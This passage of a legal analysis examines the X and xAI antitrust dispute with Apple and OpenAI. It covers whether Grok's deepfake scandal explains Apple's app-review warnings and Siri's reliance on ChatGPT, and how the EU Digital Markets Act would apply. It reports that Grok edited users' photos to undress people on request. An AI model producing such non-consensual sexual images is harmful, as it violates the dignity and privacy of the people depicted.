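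Grok's documented violations would also have made a message damaging to Apple less useful to X and xAI. Apple's rules already banned sexual content, and X's own rules prohibited users from making explicit deepfakes. Outside researchers had counted the images, and governments on several continents had objected to them. A jury could therefore have decided that some people at Apple disliked xAI, but that Apple would have removed any app that produced such images. X and xAI would then have struggled to show that the improper motive caused their loss.

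X and xAI could reasonably have replied that Apple's general ban on objectionable content is vague enough to leave room for a hidden motive. They could also have replied that the safety reason doesn't cover everything in their complaint. They filed it in August 2025, so the images of January 2026 can't explain any earlier delays in Apple's reviews.

#### Could the deepfakes explain why Grok isn't in Siri?

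The scandal may matter more to the main dispute, over ChatGPT's place in Siri. Apple told the court that the plaintiffs' theory would force it to work with chatbots regardless of their safety. By January 2026, Apple could cite Grok as an obvious example, because it had edited photos to undress people at users' request. Few phone makers would want their voice assistant to send users' photos to a chatbot that did this.

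But Apple chose ChatGPT in June 2024, and a reason that arose later can't explain that choice. In 1997, an appeals court rejected Kodak's explanation that it was protecting its patents when it refused to sell parts to independent repair firms, partly because Kodak's parts manager had testified that patents hadn't crossed his mind when the policy began. X and xAI could ask Apple's witnesses what they thought of Grok's safety in 2024 and 2025.

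The deepfakes are more relevant to what would have happened from January 2026 onwards. OpenAI, now the only defendant, could argue that Apple would not have added Grok to Siri after the scandal, whatever its contract with OpenAI said. If the jury agreed, it might award damages only for the much shorter period before the scandal. X and xAI could ask Pittman to keep the images out of the trial, since federal rules let a judge exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

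### What have the companies said?

No known statement or court filing by Musk, xAI or Apple links the removal warning to the lawsuit. The complaint predates the warning. In the statement MacRumors quoted in April, X listed safeguards against misuse and didn't accuse Apple of retaliation. The published parts of Apple's letter don't mention the suit.

The companies may have privately discussed a link between the removal threat and the lawsuit. X and xAI had accused Apple of slow app reviews, so they could reasonably have asked for Apple's records on Grok, and much of the discovery material is confidential. The public disputes over evidence in April and May were about other matters, such as Tim Cook's files and Apple's deal with Google.

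Nothing public connects the September settlement to Grok's treatment in the App Store. The confidential terms could easily have covered app reviews, for example by giving xAI a named contact at Apple or a set period to fix violations. Pittman found the terms irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI, which is consistent with such an agreement because OpenAI doesn't control app reviews, but equally consistent with a simple payment.

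Apple's behaviour since the settlement gives little reason to think it promised to treat Grok leniently. About a month later, in October, Apple tightened its rules against apps that make non-consensual sexual images. Sherman complained in December that Grok was still in the store, and it has stayed there, but it was there before the settlement too.

If Apple removed Grok in the future, xAI might still be able to sue over it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lawlor v. National Screen Service* in 1955 that dismissing an antitrust case with prejudice didn't bar a second suit over what the defendants did afterwards. However, X and xAI may have given up some future claims in the settlement.

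### How would European law treat the two disputes?

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has separate rules for app stores and for assistants such as Siri. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. The Commission has designated Apple for services including the App Store and iOS, but as of September 2026 it had not designated any virtual assistant, including Siri.

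A company normally qualifies if it meets a financial threshold and its service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. The Commission can also designate a service below those thresholds after investigating its importance, as it did with the iPad's operating system. Constantin reported that the broadcasters who asked in March for Siri to be designated relied on the second route.

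#### Favouring one assistant

Constantin's claim that Europe "wrote a rule for this argument before anyone made it" is only partly true. Several of the act's main rules stop a gatekeeper from favouring its own products. For instance, Apple must give other companies free access to the iPhone features that its own services use. But ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, so it is less clear that this entitles Grok to a connection that Apple built for a partner.

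If the Commission designated Siri, xAI would have a better argument. The act requires gatekeepers to rank products and services fairly and without discrimination. Its definition of ranking includes the prominence a virtual assistant gives a service, even when it presents only one result. xAI could argue that sending every outside question to ChatGPT is an unfair ranking. No court has decided whether the definition covers this practice.

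xAI would also have less to prove than in Texas. The act doesn't require anyone to define a market or show that the conduct raised prices, and the gatekeeper has to demonstrate that it complies. Questions about foreclosure, which are central to the American case, would hardly matter. But European rules wouldn't put Grok into Siri on American iPhones.

#### Removing an app for safety

The DMA doesn't stop Apple from removing an app that makes sexual deepfakes. It requires Apple to give developers access to the App Store on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions, and a ban on such images could meet that standard if Apple applied it evenly. xAI could complain that Apple had tolerated sexual deepfakes in another app, and it wouldn't have to prove that Apple wanted to help OpenAI.

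A removal would also do less damage to xAI in Europe, because the act makes Apple allow other app stores on the iPhone. Apple may restrict apps from those stores if they endanger the phone or its operating system, which objectionable content does not do. Apple must also justify any restrictions and show that they are strictly necessary and proportionate. In February 2025, a European store called AltStore PAL released a pornography app for iPhones. Apple had let the app through its basic security check, but objected that such apps put users at risk, especially children. xAI could have tried to offer Grok through such a store.

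European regulators can still act against the images, mainly under a separate law on online content, the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened an investigation of Grok on X under that law in January 2026.

The DMA has already affected how Apple treats a company that sues it. In March 2024 Apple closed a developer account that Epic's Swedish subsidiary needed to open its own app store in Europe, and called Epic untrustworthy. The Commission asked Apple for an explanation under the act, and within days Apple restored the account, saying Epic had promised to follow Apple's rules. In the United States, Epic had needed a court order to protect even its developer tools.
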